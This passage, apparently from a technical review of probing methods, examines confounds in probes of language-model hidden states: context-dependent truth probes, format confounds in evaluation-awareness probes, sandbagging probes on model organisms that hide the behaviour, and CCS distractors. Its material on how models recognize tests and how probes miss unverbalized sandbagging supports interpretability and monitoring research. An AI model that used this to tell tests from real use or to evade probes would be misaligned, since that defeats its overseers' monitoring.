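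They then replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points they measured the probe's margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)], summed over questions q

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. Both answers follow the same conversation, so any constant the conversation adds to φ cancels. The question sets contain equal numbers of true "Yes" and true "No" answers, so a general drift towards "Yes" cancels too. A negative margin therefore requires an interaction between the context and the item.

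In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Length alone cannot explain this, because the generic questions came after as many turns. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions inside these conversations, which favours stability on those questions. But the order of the conditions was the same in every layer they tested, so the choice of layer probably matters little.

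The reversals coincided with changes in the model's own answers. The table shows the share of questions that Gemma-3-27B answered correctly in each context. A dash marks an unreported combination.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
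| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Training on opposite day made the probe robust to one way of changing the expected answer, but not to others. The consciousness questions are a contestable test because their labels are correct only if a model is right to deny having conscious experiences. The chakras conversation is less contestable because its claims are less ambiguous.

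The model might have changed its estimate of the facts, or it might only have been role-playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing, and they have a good experiment to support it. They replayed both sides of an argument, scripted by a language model, in which one model claims to be conscious and another denies it. After a few turns, the probe's reading swung back and forth with the speaker. A lasting change in the model's estimate would not reverse at every turn. On this account, the probe measures something close to truth in context, where the context includes the character who is speaking.

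Stories had much weaker effects. The margins hardly changed after the model told a story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still less than after the conversations. These results don't show that the probe tracks real-world truth within fiction, because the user asked the questions after the story had ended, when the subject is naturally the real world again. The stories did not test statements made inside the fiction, like the one inside the dream in the Oslo table.

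The evidence comes from a few conversations, mostly with one model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of the conversation. Qwen3-14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but its answers to the consciousness questions were no better than chance even with an empty prompt, so those questions could not be used to test for a reversal.

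Context can also change the effect of adding a direction to the hidden states. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" in an empty prompt. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction pushed it towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as in the empty prompt, so a direction that passes a test in one long conversation can fail in another.

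## When the format predicts the label

Most of the experiments so far put both classes of items into the same templates. A different problem arises when the layout differs between the classes. Suppose an experimenter takes true statements about cities from one file and false statements from another, and only the true statements end with a period. A probe on the last token can then reach 100% accuracy by detecting the period. The period is a format confound, a difference in layout or wording that correlates with the label, so a probe can use it to predict the label.

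When both classes share a template, the template term a(t) cancels from the difference of class means. If all true statements have template A and all false ones template B, it no longer cancels:

d = [b̄(true) − b̄(false)] + [a(A) − a(B)] + [c̄(true, A) − c̄(false, B)]

The constant shift between templates is now part of the probe direction, and it can easily be larger than the part that comes from truth.

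If the format matches the label on every item, a probe that detects only the format can be as accurate as one that detects only the concept, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a probe detects. Similarly, a probe for the model's coming answer can match a truth probe when the model always answers correctly. Testing on held-out items from the same files doesn't help, because the format still matches the label there. Neither does testing on new datasets with the same correlation. A partial confound is also enough to mislead, because a probe that detects only the format is 95% accurate if format and label agree on 95% of items.

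### Benchmark questions and user requests

Probes for evaluation awareness are especially prone to this confound, because benchmark questions and users' messages usually look different. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argued that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct internally represents the difference between tests and real use. They built their preferred probe from pairs of short dialogues that ask the model whether it is being evaluated. The assistant answers with the letter for "Yes" in one version and the letter for "No" in the other. They took the difference between the mean hidden states at the two answers as a direction, then scored each new prompt by projecting every token onto it and averaging.

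On stages_oversight, a set of test-like and deployment-like prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had not simply exploited spurious correlations. But length and special characters are only two of many surface cues that might separate the prompts, and they also chose the probe's layer by its score on this set.

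They then applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those about roleplaying and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar. They suggest that the model may recognize many safety evaluations as artificial.

The two versions of a training pair differ only in the answer, so their layout cannot predict the label. The confound arises when the probe is applied to other datasets. Nguyen and colleagues validated the probe on evaluation prompts from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and deployment prompts from collections of real users' requests. They noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structured elements, and that users' maths questions could also score as test-like. For another of their probes, the training data already had the confound, because it contrasted theory-of-mind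 questions with ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. That probe had an AUROC of 0.794 on stages_oversight.

### Crossing context with format

An experimenter can separate two properties that usually occur together by building all four combinations of them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or conversational). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The conversational deployment prompts are user requests, taken from opening messages in ShareGPT. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to make the deployment prompts in benchmark format. The conversational evaluation prompts are the first turn of each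 dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

ShareGPT messages were much shorter than benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters against 248. Devbunova therefore sampled the messages to match the benchmark questions' distribution of lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. She trained logistic regression probes on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only benchmark questions and ordinary user requests for a standard probe and all four sets for a paired probe. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

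| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten user requests | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MuTual first turns | evaluation | conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | deployment | conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the standard probe, changing the context while keeping the format moves the share by an average of 2 percentage points, while changing the format moves it by 97. Results at other layers were almost the same.

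When Devbunova had user requests rewritten in an academic tone but without a benchmark layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language was not the cause. Small layout details did matter. Some of the rewritten questions contained an "Answer:" field that the rewriting model had filled in. With those fields present, the probe classified 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing them raised the share to 94 to 95%, probably because the filled-in answers had changed the end of the prompt, where the probe reads.

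These results show that the standard probe relies on format, but it may still be right to classify the rewritten requests as evaluation. A multiple-choice question with four options is good evidence of a test, and a person who didn't know its source would probably also take it for one. Devbunova's labels record each prompt's origin, which the model isn't given. A probe that accurately measured the model's own prediction of whether a prompt is a test might therefore also classify most rewritten requests as evaluation.

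The MuTual prompts have the opposite problem. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so even a model that is good at recognizing evaluations could reasonably treat it as ordinary conversation. Devbunova calls this set a proxy. A stronger crossed design would put evidence about the context into the text. For example, a casual message could include a note that somebody will grade the reply, and a user could explain that a multiple-choice question is from their homework.

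### What the paired probe could have learned

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that probes can learn evaluation context once format no longer predicts the label. But she split the pooled prompts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the training and test sets both contain prompts from all four datasets. The probe could therefore succeed by learning which datasets belong to which label.

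A linear probe can do this easily. If the mean hidden states of four datasets do not all lie in one plane, then for any assignment of +1 and −1 to the datasets there is a w and a b with

w · μᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

where μᵢ is the mean of dataset i and yᵢ is its assigned value. Provided the items stay close enough to their means, the probe will classify them correctly, whatever the assignment was. There are three ways to divide four datasets into two pairs. One corresponds to context and one to format. The last puts benchmark questions with ordinary user requests, and rewritten requests with MuTual, which corresponds to no obvious concept. Training a probe on that last division would be a useful control. If it also scored close to 100%, the paired probe's accuracy would be no evidence that it had found evaluation context.

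The datasets contain many other cues. Only the rewritten requests carry the style of the rewriting model, and Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary user requests, so the MuTual turns are shorter than the rest. The paired probe's 100% on MuTual is suspicious because those turns contain so little evidence of evaluation.

Her test on new datasets suggests the same thing. Both probes classified 0% of 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although the rule that labeled MuTual "evaluation" would give all these prompts the same label. This result doesn't support the claim that the paired probe learned a general concept. An evaluation-aware model might also miss these prompts, though, because a request for help with a crime can look like a real user's message.

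In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide a test that does not depend on a split within the four datasets. They reused Devbunova's crossed design, with 5,733 prompts, but trained their probes on separate contrast pairs, following Nguyen and colleagues' method. Across ten Gemma models, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer and from 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers.

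Those best-layer scores are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of prompts. If each dataset formed a tight cluster along the probe direction, AUROC would depend only on the order of the four clusters. A direction that ordered them at random would score 1.0 or 0.75 with probability 1/6 each, so a third of unrelated directions would score at least 0.75. Real clusters overlap, which pulls scores towards 0.5, but choosing the best of 25 to 47 layers raises the reported score. A fair comparison would also choose the best layer for each neutral direction. More datasets in each cell would help even more, because the experimenter could then train on some and test on others.

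Nayan and colleagues also asked the models themselves to classify the crossed prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491. The models apparently relied on format as well.

In another experiment, they trained a probe on stages_oversight prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out ones. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98. They conclude that the rewrites destroy the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. However, the rewrites add the same text, such as a request to answer in a particular data format, to prompts of both classes. Any difference in layout between the classes remains, so the experiment cannot rule out a format confound.

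### Regressing out the dataset

Another approach is to estimate the part of each hidden state that the format predicts and subtract it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied this to probes for kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). The instructions around each problem were the same. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

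They then fitted a regression that predicts the hidden state from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted the predictions from the hidden states, a new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion does not follow, because every deductive problem comes from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Dataset identity and the label are the same variable. Leaving aside the other two predictors and a small penalty in the regression, what remains of each hidden state after the subtraction is

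rᵢ = hᵢ − h̄(dataset of i)

The remainders average to zero within each dataset, and therefore within each kind of reasoning. With equal class means and equal class sizes, the best multi-class logistic regression has all its weights at zero, so it does no better than chance. This would happen whether or not the model represented the kind of reasoning.

The same procedure would "remove" truth from the city statements if the true ones came from one file and the false ones from another. Regressing out the file, which is the same as centring by source, would take a near-perfect truth probe down to 50%. Centring by template carries the same risk, because the constant it removes is harmless only if each template contains a similar mix of both classes.

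Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, without dataset identity, to future work. Even that version could remove part of what the probe should detect, because it would still subtract the effect of response length, which may result from the kind of reasoning the model does.

Their demonstration of the confound is nevertheless sound. A probe trained to identify the dataset also reached 100% accuracy, and no analysis of these labels could distinguish it from a probe for reasoning. A classifier that uses only the number of answer options should reach about 67%, since two options always mean abduction and four leave a choice between the other two types of reasoning. They report 33.3% for that classifier, so its fit probably failed. When they kept only the two datasets with four options, the probe remained nearly perfect,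 so other differences, such as vocabulary and subject, are enough to separate them.

Two further experiments bear more directly on whether the model uses distinct kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues compared each of the model's written solutions with short descriptions of three reasoning types, and the closest description matched the dataset's label 42.5% of the time. They also took at most 15 problems the model had got wrong and added directions between the classes to its hidden states. Five of 20 random directions restored correct answers at least as well as the directions between classes. Both results are compatible with a single general strategy, but the descriptions are a crude measure and 15 problems are too few to exclude a moderate effect. A better test, which they also propose, would use different kinds of reasoning within one dataset.

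### When the text gives the behaviour away

Wording can reveal a label even when the layout is the same. If an experimenter produces sandbagging by telling the model to underperform, or the model writes in its reasoning that it will answer wrongly, a probe can detect that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, measured how much probes depend on such clues for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

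The paper also used model organisms that had learned to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, probe scores for bias fell to 0.58, from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and scores for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. Some of the drop may instead come from training the behaviour into the model, which can change how the model represents it.

Unlike a stray period, an instruction to underperform is a genuine cause of sandbagging, so a probe that detects it may give useful warnings. But a person or another language model could find the same evidence by reading the transcript. The main reason to use a probe is to catch behaviour that the text does not reveal, and a test that doesn't filter out textual evidence cannot measure how well the probe does this.

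Leaving a system prompt's tokens out of a probe's average may not remove the evidence of the label, because the prompt can still influence the remaining hidden states.

Deleting words can create new problems. *The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML 2026 paper, tested probes for malicious requests and found that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. The paper describes this as a collapse, but an AUROC that far below 0.5 indicates a reversed ranking, not a lost signal. This could have happened because the deletions altered malicious requests more than benign ones and so introduced a new difference in form. The paper's other test avoids deletion by using benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent.

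### What text alone can predict

A researcher can also measure a confound by training a classifier on the text alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for each of several probes on Qwen3-1.7B. The questions covered science, history, culture and cinema, and some concerned events after the model's training data ended. The probes read the last token of the prompt. The text classifiers used word counts or simple features such as a question's length and the year it mentions. Some also used its subject area and expected difficulty. Kazei reported each probe's margin over the best text classifier.

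A probe for whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff was 98.2% accurate. Classifiers that saw only text features reached 94.0 to 95.2%, largely because nearly every question about later events named a year. The probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model knows where its knowledge ends.

The probe beat word counts by about 3 points or less at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, and it did worse than word counts on obscure questions. Its largest margin on Qwen was 7.4 points, for distinguishing refusals from confidently wrong answers. The prepared-answer objection applies to this result, because most refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff" and the ten tokens that the probe direction favoured most were all forms of "as". The extra information in the hidden state may have been the opening of the coming reply.

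Small margins need caution because Kazei compared the best of 29 probe layers with the best of only four text classifiers. This can produce a small positive margin even when there is no signal. A low margin on one model also doesn't establish a general limit. On two sets of trivia questions, the probe for correctness in Llama-3.2-3B beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 points.

Comparing a probe with a text baseline cannot show whether the probe detects something "beyond the text". With fixed weights, the prompt determines the hidden state, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. If a probe beats the baseline, this shows only that it uses information the baseline missed. A probe that only matches the baseline is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the concept even when word counts predict it equally well.

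The comparison is more informative on items where the surface cues point to the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request demands of an AI agent, such as information from an outside source. They then wrote 220 misleading requests. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a request to check an inventory, but the request already gives the number. On this set, probes on four models beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points, and the classifiers tested included one built on sentence embeddings. Common keywords therefore cannot explain most of what those probes had learned.

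### Pairs that differ only in framing

Matched pairs remove differences between datasets by using each item in both classes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing. One version says that the model is talking to "a real user" and the other that it is talking to "an AI evaluator". They subtracted the hidden states at the last token and averaged the differences. In the notation used above, the result is

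v = a(user) − a(evaluator) + [c̄(user) − c̄(evaluator)]

The item terms b(x) are the same in both versions, so they cancel exactly. Therefore, the subject, length and layout of the 16 items cannot produce this direction by themselves.

The framing words do not cancel, because "AI" and "real" each appear in only one version. The direction may therefore partly distinguish machines from people, or real things from artificial ones. Adding pairs with "a human evaluator" and "an AI user" would separate the kind of speaker from the speaker's purpose. Negated versions, such as "You are not talking to an AI evaluator", would keep the word "AI" but reverse the sentence's meaning. The experiment would also need several wordings, because 16 items in one pair of frames still provide only one comparison between frames.

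The test set can be confounded even when the training set is matched. Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on real conversations from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer but fell below chance at several others. All the deployment prompts came from WildChat and all the evaluation prompts from MASK, so the dataset again predicted the label. A direction could score well by overlapping with any difference between the two datasets. Heidari and colleagues checked random directions and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. That control makes an accidental overlap less likely, but it does not rule out a systematic one, such as between "real user" and the casual style of real users.

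Another test used only prompts from MASK, so the source was constant. If the direction measures awareness of evaluation, the model should mention being tested more often on prompts that score as more test-like. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of a random direction. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness, leaving little variation to predict.

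Moving hidden states towards the evaluation side of the direction made such remarks more common. But a direction built partly from the word "evaluator" might do this simply by making the model more likely to write about evaluators.

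## Templates in unsupervised probing

A supervised probe can exploit a difference in format only if the difference correlates with the label. An unsupervised probe trains without labels, so it detects whichever feature of the hidden states best fits its objective, and that feature may have nothing to do with truth. The template affects which features are present and how strongly they vary, so it helps determine what the probe detects.

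Researchers accept this risk because labels have problems too. People make mistakes, and they can't label questions that only the model can answer. A probe trained on human judgements may also learn to predict what people believe, even when the model represents something else as true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to a clear question. The method has five steps:

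1. Put each question into a template and append each of two opposed answers. For a film review, both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends with "positive" (x⁺) and the other with "negative" (x⁻). Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Record the hidden state of the last token in each text.
3. Normalize each side separately, by subtracting the mean state of all the x⁺ texts from every x⁺ state and the mean state of all the x⁻ texts from every x⁻ state.
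4. Train a linear probe p(x) = σ(θ · h + b) to minimize the loss below, averaged over all pairs.
5. Answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

The loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returns 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

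Neither term determines which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the test labels and kept the better one. This slightly inflates low scores, since random guessing on 400 test items would average about 52%. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, so the side where the combined statement falls should be the "false" one.

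### Why each side needs its own mean

The two texts in a contrast pair end with different words, and one gives the right answer while the other gives the wrong one. The difference in wording is usually much easier to detect. Suppose the probe learned only to recognize the word "positive". It would give every x⁺ a probability near 1 and every x⁻ a probability near 0. Both losses would be near zero, yet the probe would classify every review as positive.

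Subtracting each side's mean removes this solution, because the word "positive" contributes the same amount to every x⁺ state and that contribution is part of the mean. Correctness varies from review to review, since "positive" is right for some and wrong for others. If the reviews are balanced, the contribution of correctness averages to zero on each side, so the subtraction does not remove it.

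Burns and colleagues centred the activations for each appended answer separately, as if the answer were a template. They also normalized each prompt template separately, which removes any constant shift between templates.

### Accuracy across prompts

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and yes/no questions about a passage. They report using 8 to 13 prompts for each dataset. The baseline was the answer the model gave the higher probability, after a calibration that made it choose the two answers equally often. The averages below leave out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

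| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

T5 gained 12.7 points, which accounts for more than 60% of CCS's four-point advantage over the baseline. On RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than the baseline. GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the causal design of today's chat models, improved from 56.0% to 61.7%.

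CCS was about half as sensitive to the prompt as the model's own answers, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts. However, in the main experiments, a single probe was trained on all of a dataset's prompts and tested on new questions in those same prompts. The standard deviation therefore measures variation among templates used in training, after normalization has removed each template's constant shift. It does not show how the probe would do on a new template.

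Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% when applied to the model's encoder, where attention runs in both directions, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the answer. Since correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, the unusual format, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused the drop.

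### Random words and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested what CCS finds when the prompts contain another prominent feature. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. They then trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 50 random starting points.

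Accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and a method using the first principal component of the differences between paired states, also mostly learned the random word.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that this can happen because the model may also represent the combination of the appended answer and the random word. A probe that detected only the random word would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get equal probabilities. In the table, t is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and r is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

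| What the direction encodes | Value in x⁺ | Value in x⁻ | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appended answer | +1 | −1 | removed |
| Whether the answer is right | t | −t | remains, low loss |
| The random word | r | r | remains, high loss |
| The combination of answer and random word | r | −r | remains, low loss |

The combination has opposite values in the two texts, just as correctness does, so the CCS objective does not favour correctness over it. For each question, a probe that uses the combination returns r, which identifies the random word.

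Random words at the end of a prompt are unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduces her as an expert on the sentiment of reviews, then says, at random, that she thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion did not have this effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, but repeating it several times did. The probes may still not represent Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end.

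In a third experiment, the examples before the question showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give her opinion on the question itself. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. The rest predicted the right answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting points. This result may depend on the model, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

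### Does consistency identify knowledge?

Farquhar and colleagues also give a general argument. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero, and the probe's answer to question q is h(q). A perfect loss is therefore compatible with any set of answers. Also, for any existing probe, there is another with exactly the same loss that gives whatever answers one chooses (the proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss). If CCS finds knowledge, something other than the loss must explain it, such as which features are prominent in the hidden states.

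The proof allows any function, while CCS trains a linear probe, which cannot count letters unless the model already represents the count along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every rule, but the "Banana" results show that linear probes can express at least some irrelevant ones.

Transfer between datasets is a stronger reply. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews and tested it across their datasets, average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on each dataset separately. A feature specific to product reviews could not have produced this result, so with ordinary templates CCS often finds something that different tasks share. This could be truth, or it could be whether an answer fits the text before it, including Alice's opinion if the text mentions it.

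Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has so few features that behave like truth that researchers could examine each one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. For the same reason, they expect that adding more consistency requirements won't solve the problem. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture that their experiments didn't test.

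### Why prominent features win

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the CCS loss's two terms to study how the loss leads to prominent features. They used five datasets on which CCS works well, with 87 to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 81 to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60 to 70% with the consistency loss alone.

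The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, because confident probabilities require states to lie far from zero along the probe direction. Consistency alone, by contrast, can be satisfied by a direction along which the states hardly vary, whether or not that direction means anything, because every probability is then close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1.

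Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variation. With θ · x⁺ and θ · x⁻ as the positions of the two states along a direction, one can write their idea as a ratio of sums over all pairs:

R(θ) = Σ (θ · x⁺ + θ · x⁻)² / Σ [(θ · x⁺)² + (θ · x⁻)²]

The ratio is 0 if the two positions in each pair are exactly opposite, 2 if they are equal, and about 1 if they are unrelated. The directions that minimize this ratio are solutions of an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. The calculation needs no random starting point, so repeated runs give the same answer.

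The change also made the result less dependent on which token was read. On statements about cities, the first principal component of the paired differences was 99% accurate at the appended answer but 51% at the period after it. Two versions of the relative method scored 99% at both tokens. Ordinary CCS did nearly as well on these statements, but on SNLI, the dataset of picture descriptions, it averaged 71% at the answer and 85% at the period. The standard deviations across random starts were 14 and 6 points, respectively.

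Schouten and Bloem find that the datasets where CCS is unreliable are those whose contrast pairs fail to isolate a single feature. A wide spread of results across random starts therefore suggests that several features may fit the loss. But a narrow spread is not evidence that the probes have found truth. When the prompt includes Alice's explicit opinion, Chinchilla's CCS probes no longer split into two groups, because most have learned her opinion. The relative method has the same limitation, since a direction for agreeing with Alice can also have opposite values within each pair.

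### Removing distractors with clusters

If a distractor divides the texts into groups, one remedy is to find the groups and normalize each one separately. Laurito and colleagues propose this method, which they call cluster normalization. They average the two hidden states in each contrast pair, cluster the averages, and subtract the means of x⁺ and x⁻ within each cluster.

Suppose the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed". In the "Banana" cluster, r is always +1, so the combination of answer and random word is constant across the x⁺ texts and constant across the x⁻ texts. Subtracting the mean of each set therefore removes it. Correctness remains because t still varies within the cluster. Averaging each pair before clustering should keep correctness from defining the clusters, since t and −t cancel.

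Laurito and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Inserted text | Method | Accuracy, ordinary normalization | Accuracy, cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalization recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. The distraction was also weaker than in the earlier experiments. Alice's opinion left most of the CCS probes on Mistral near chance at predicting sentiment, but only a few of them predicted her opinion, so inserted text can make a probe inaccurate without becoming what it detects.

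The method can fail if the average of a pair still contains the answer. Both texts include the same film review, and the model may represent the review's sentiment whichever word comes at the end. If the algorithm then separates positive from negative reviews, "positive" is the right answer throughout one cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes correctness along with everything else. Centring by source carries the same risk when each source contains only one class. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages carry no information about knowledge. The gains in the table suggest that this problem did not seriously harm the results on their data.

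### Three prompts an experimenter might choose

Even without adding "Banana" to a prompt, a researcher has to choose some wording. Farquhar and colleagues compared three natural wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The literal prompt begins with instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The professor prompt describes a Professor Smith who was given the same instructions. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the default prompt than with the other two, especially for k-means and the principal-component method. The differences were less systematic on two T5 models, and the one without instruction tuning mostly performed at chance.

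Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| First principal component, with or without clusters | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

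Cluster normalization made almost no difference with the professor prompt. Laurito and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a distracting feature from a change in the knowledge feature itself. "Banana" is a distracting feature, separate from what the model knows, so removing it leaves the knowledge intact. They think the professor prompt leads the model to simulate somebody with better knowledge, which changes the feature the probe should find and leaves no distracting feature to remove.

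The distinction is useful, but the results do not show that the knowledge feature changed. Logistic regression, a supervised linear probe, was equally accurate under all three prompts. The instructions may only have made an existing feature more prominent, which would help an unsupervised method but make no difference to a supervised one. A distractor may also remain under the default prompt without forming clusters if it varies by degree, such as how closely a claim resembles a popular belief. The simulated expert seems to matter little, since adding the professor to the literal instructions improved CCS by only 0.03 and did not improve the principal-component method.

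Cross-template transfer could help decide between these explanations. The experimenter would train a logistic regression under the professor prompt, centre the hidden states under each prompt, and test the probe on new claims under the default prompt. If the probe's score stayed near 0.81, the same direction would still encode the answer, and only its prominence would have changed. A large drop would support the explanation that the feature itself had changed.

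Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions to answer literally should not affect a probe that detects knowledge. This is a version of the invariance argument, and it has the same weakness. An instruction may lead the model to evaluate a claim it otherwise wouldn't, and Burns and colleagues list such active evaluation among the conditions for CCS to work. Sensitivity to the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the probe detects something other than knowledge.

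It is still a practical problem, because a researcher without labels can't compare the three prompts and keep the best. Nothing in the method indicates which one to trust, and choosing by test accuracy brings back the supervision that the method was meant to avoid. Burns and colleagues did this in a side experiment on small training sets, where they used the prompt on which the model's own answers were most accurate.

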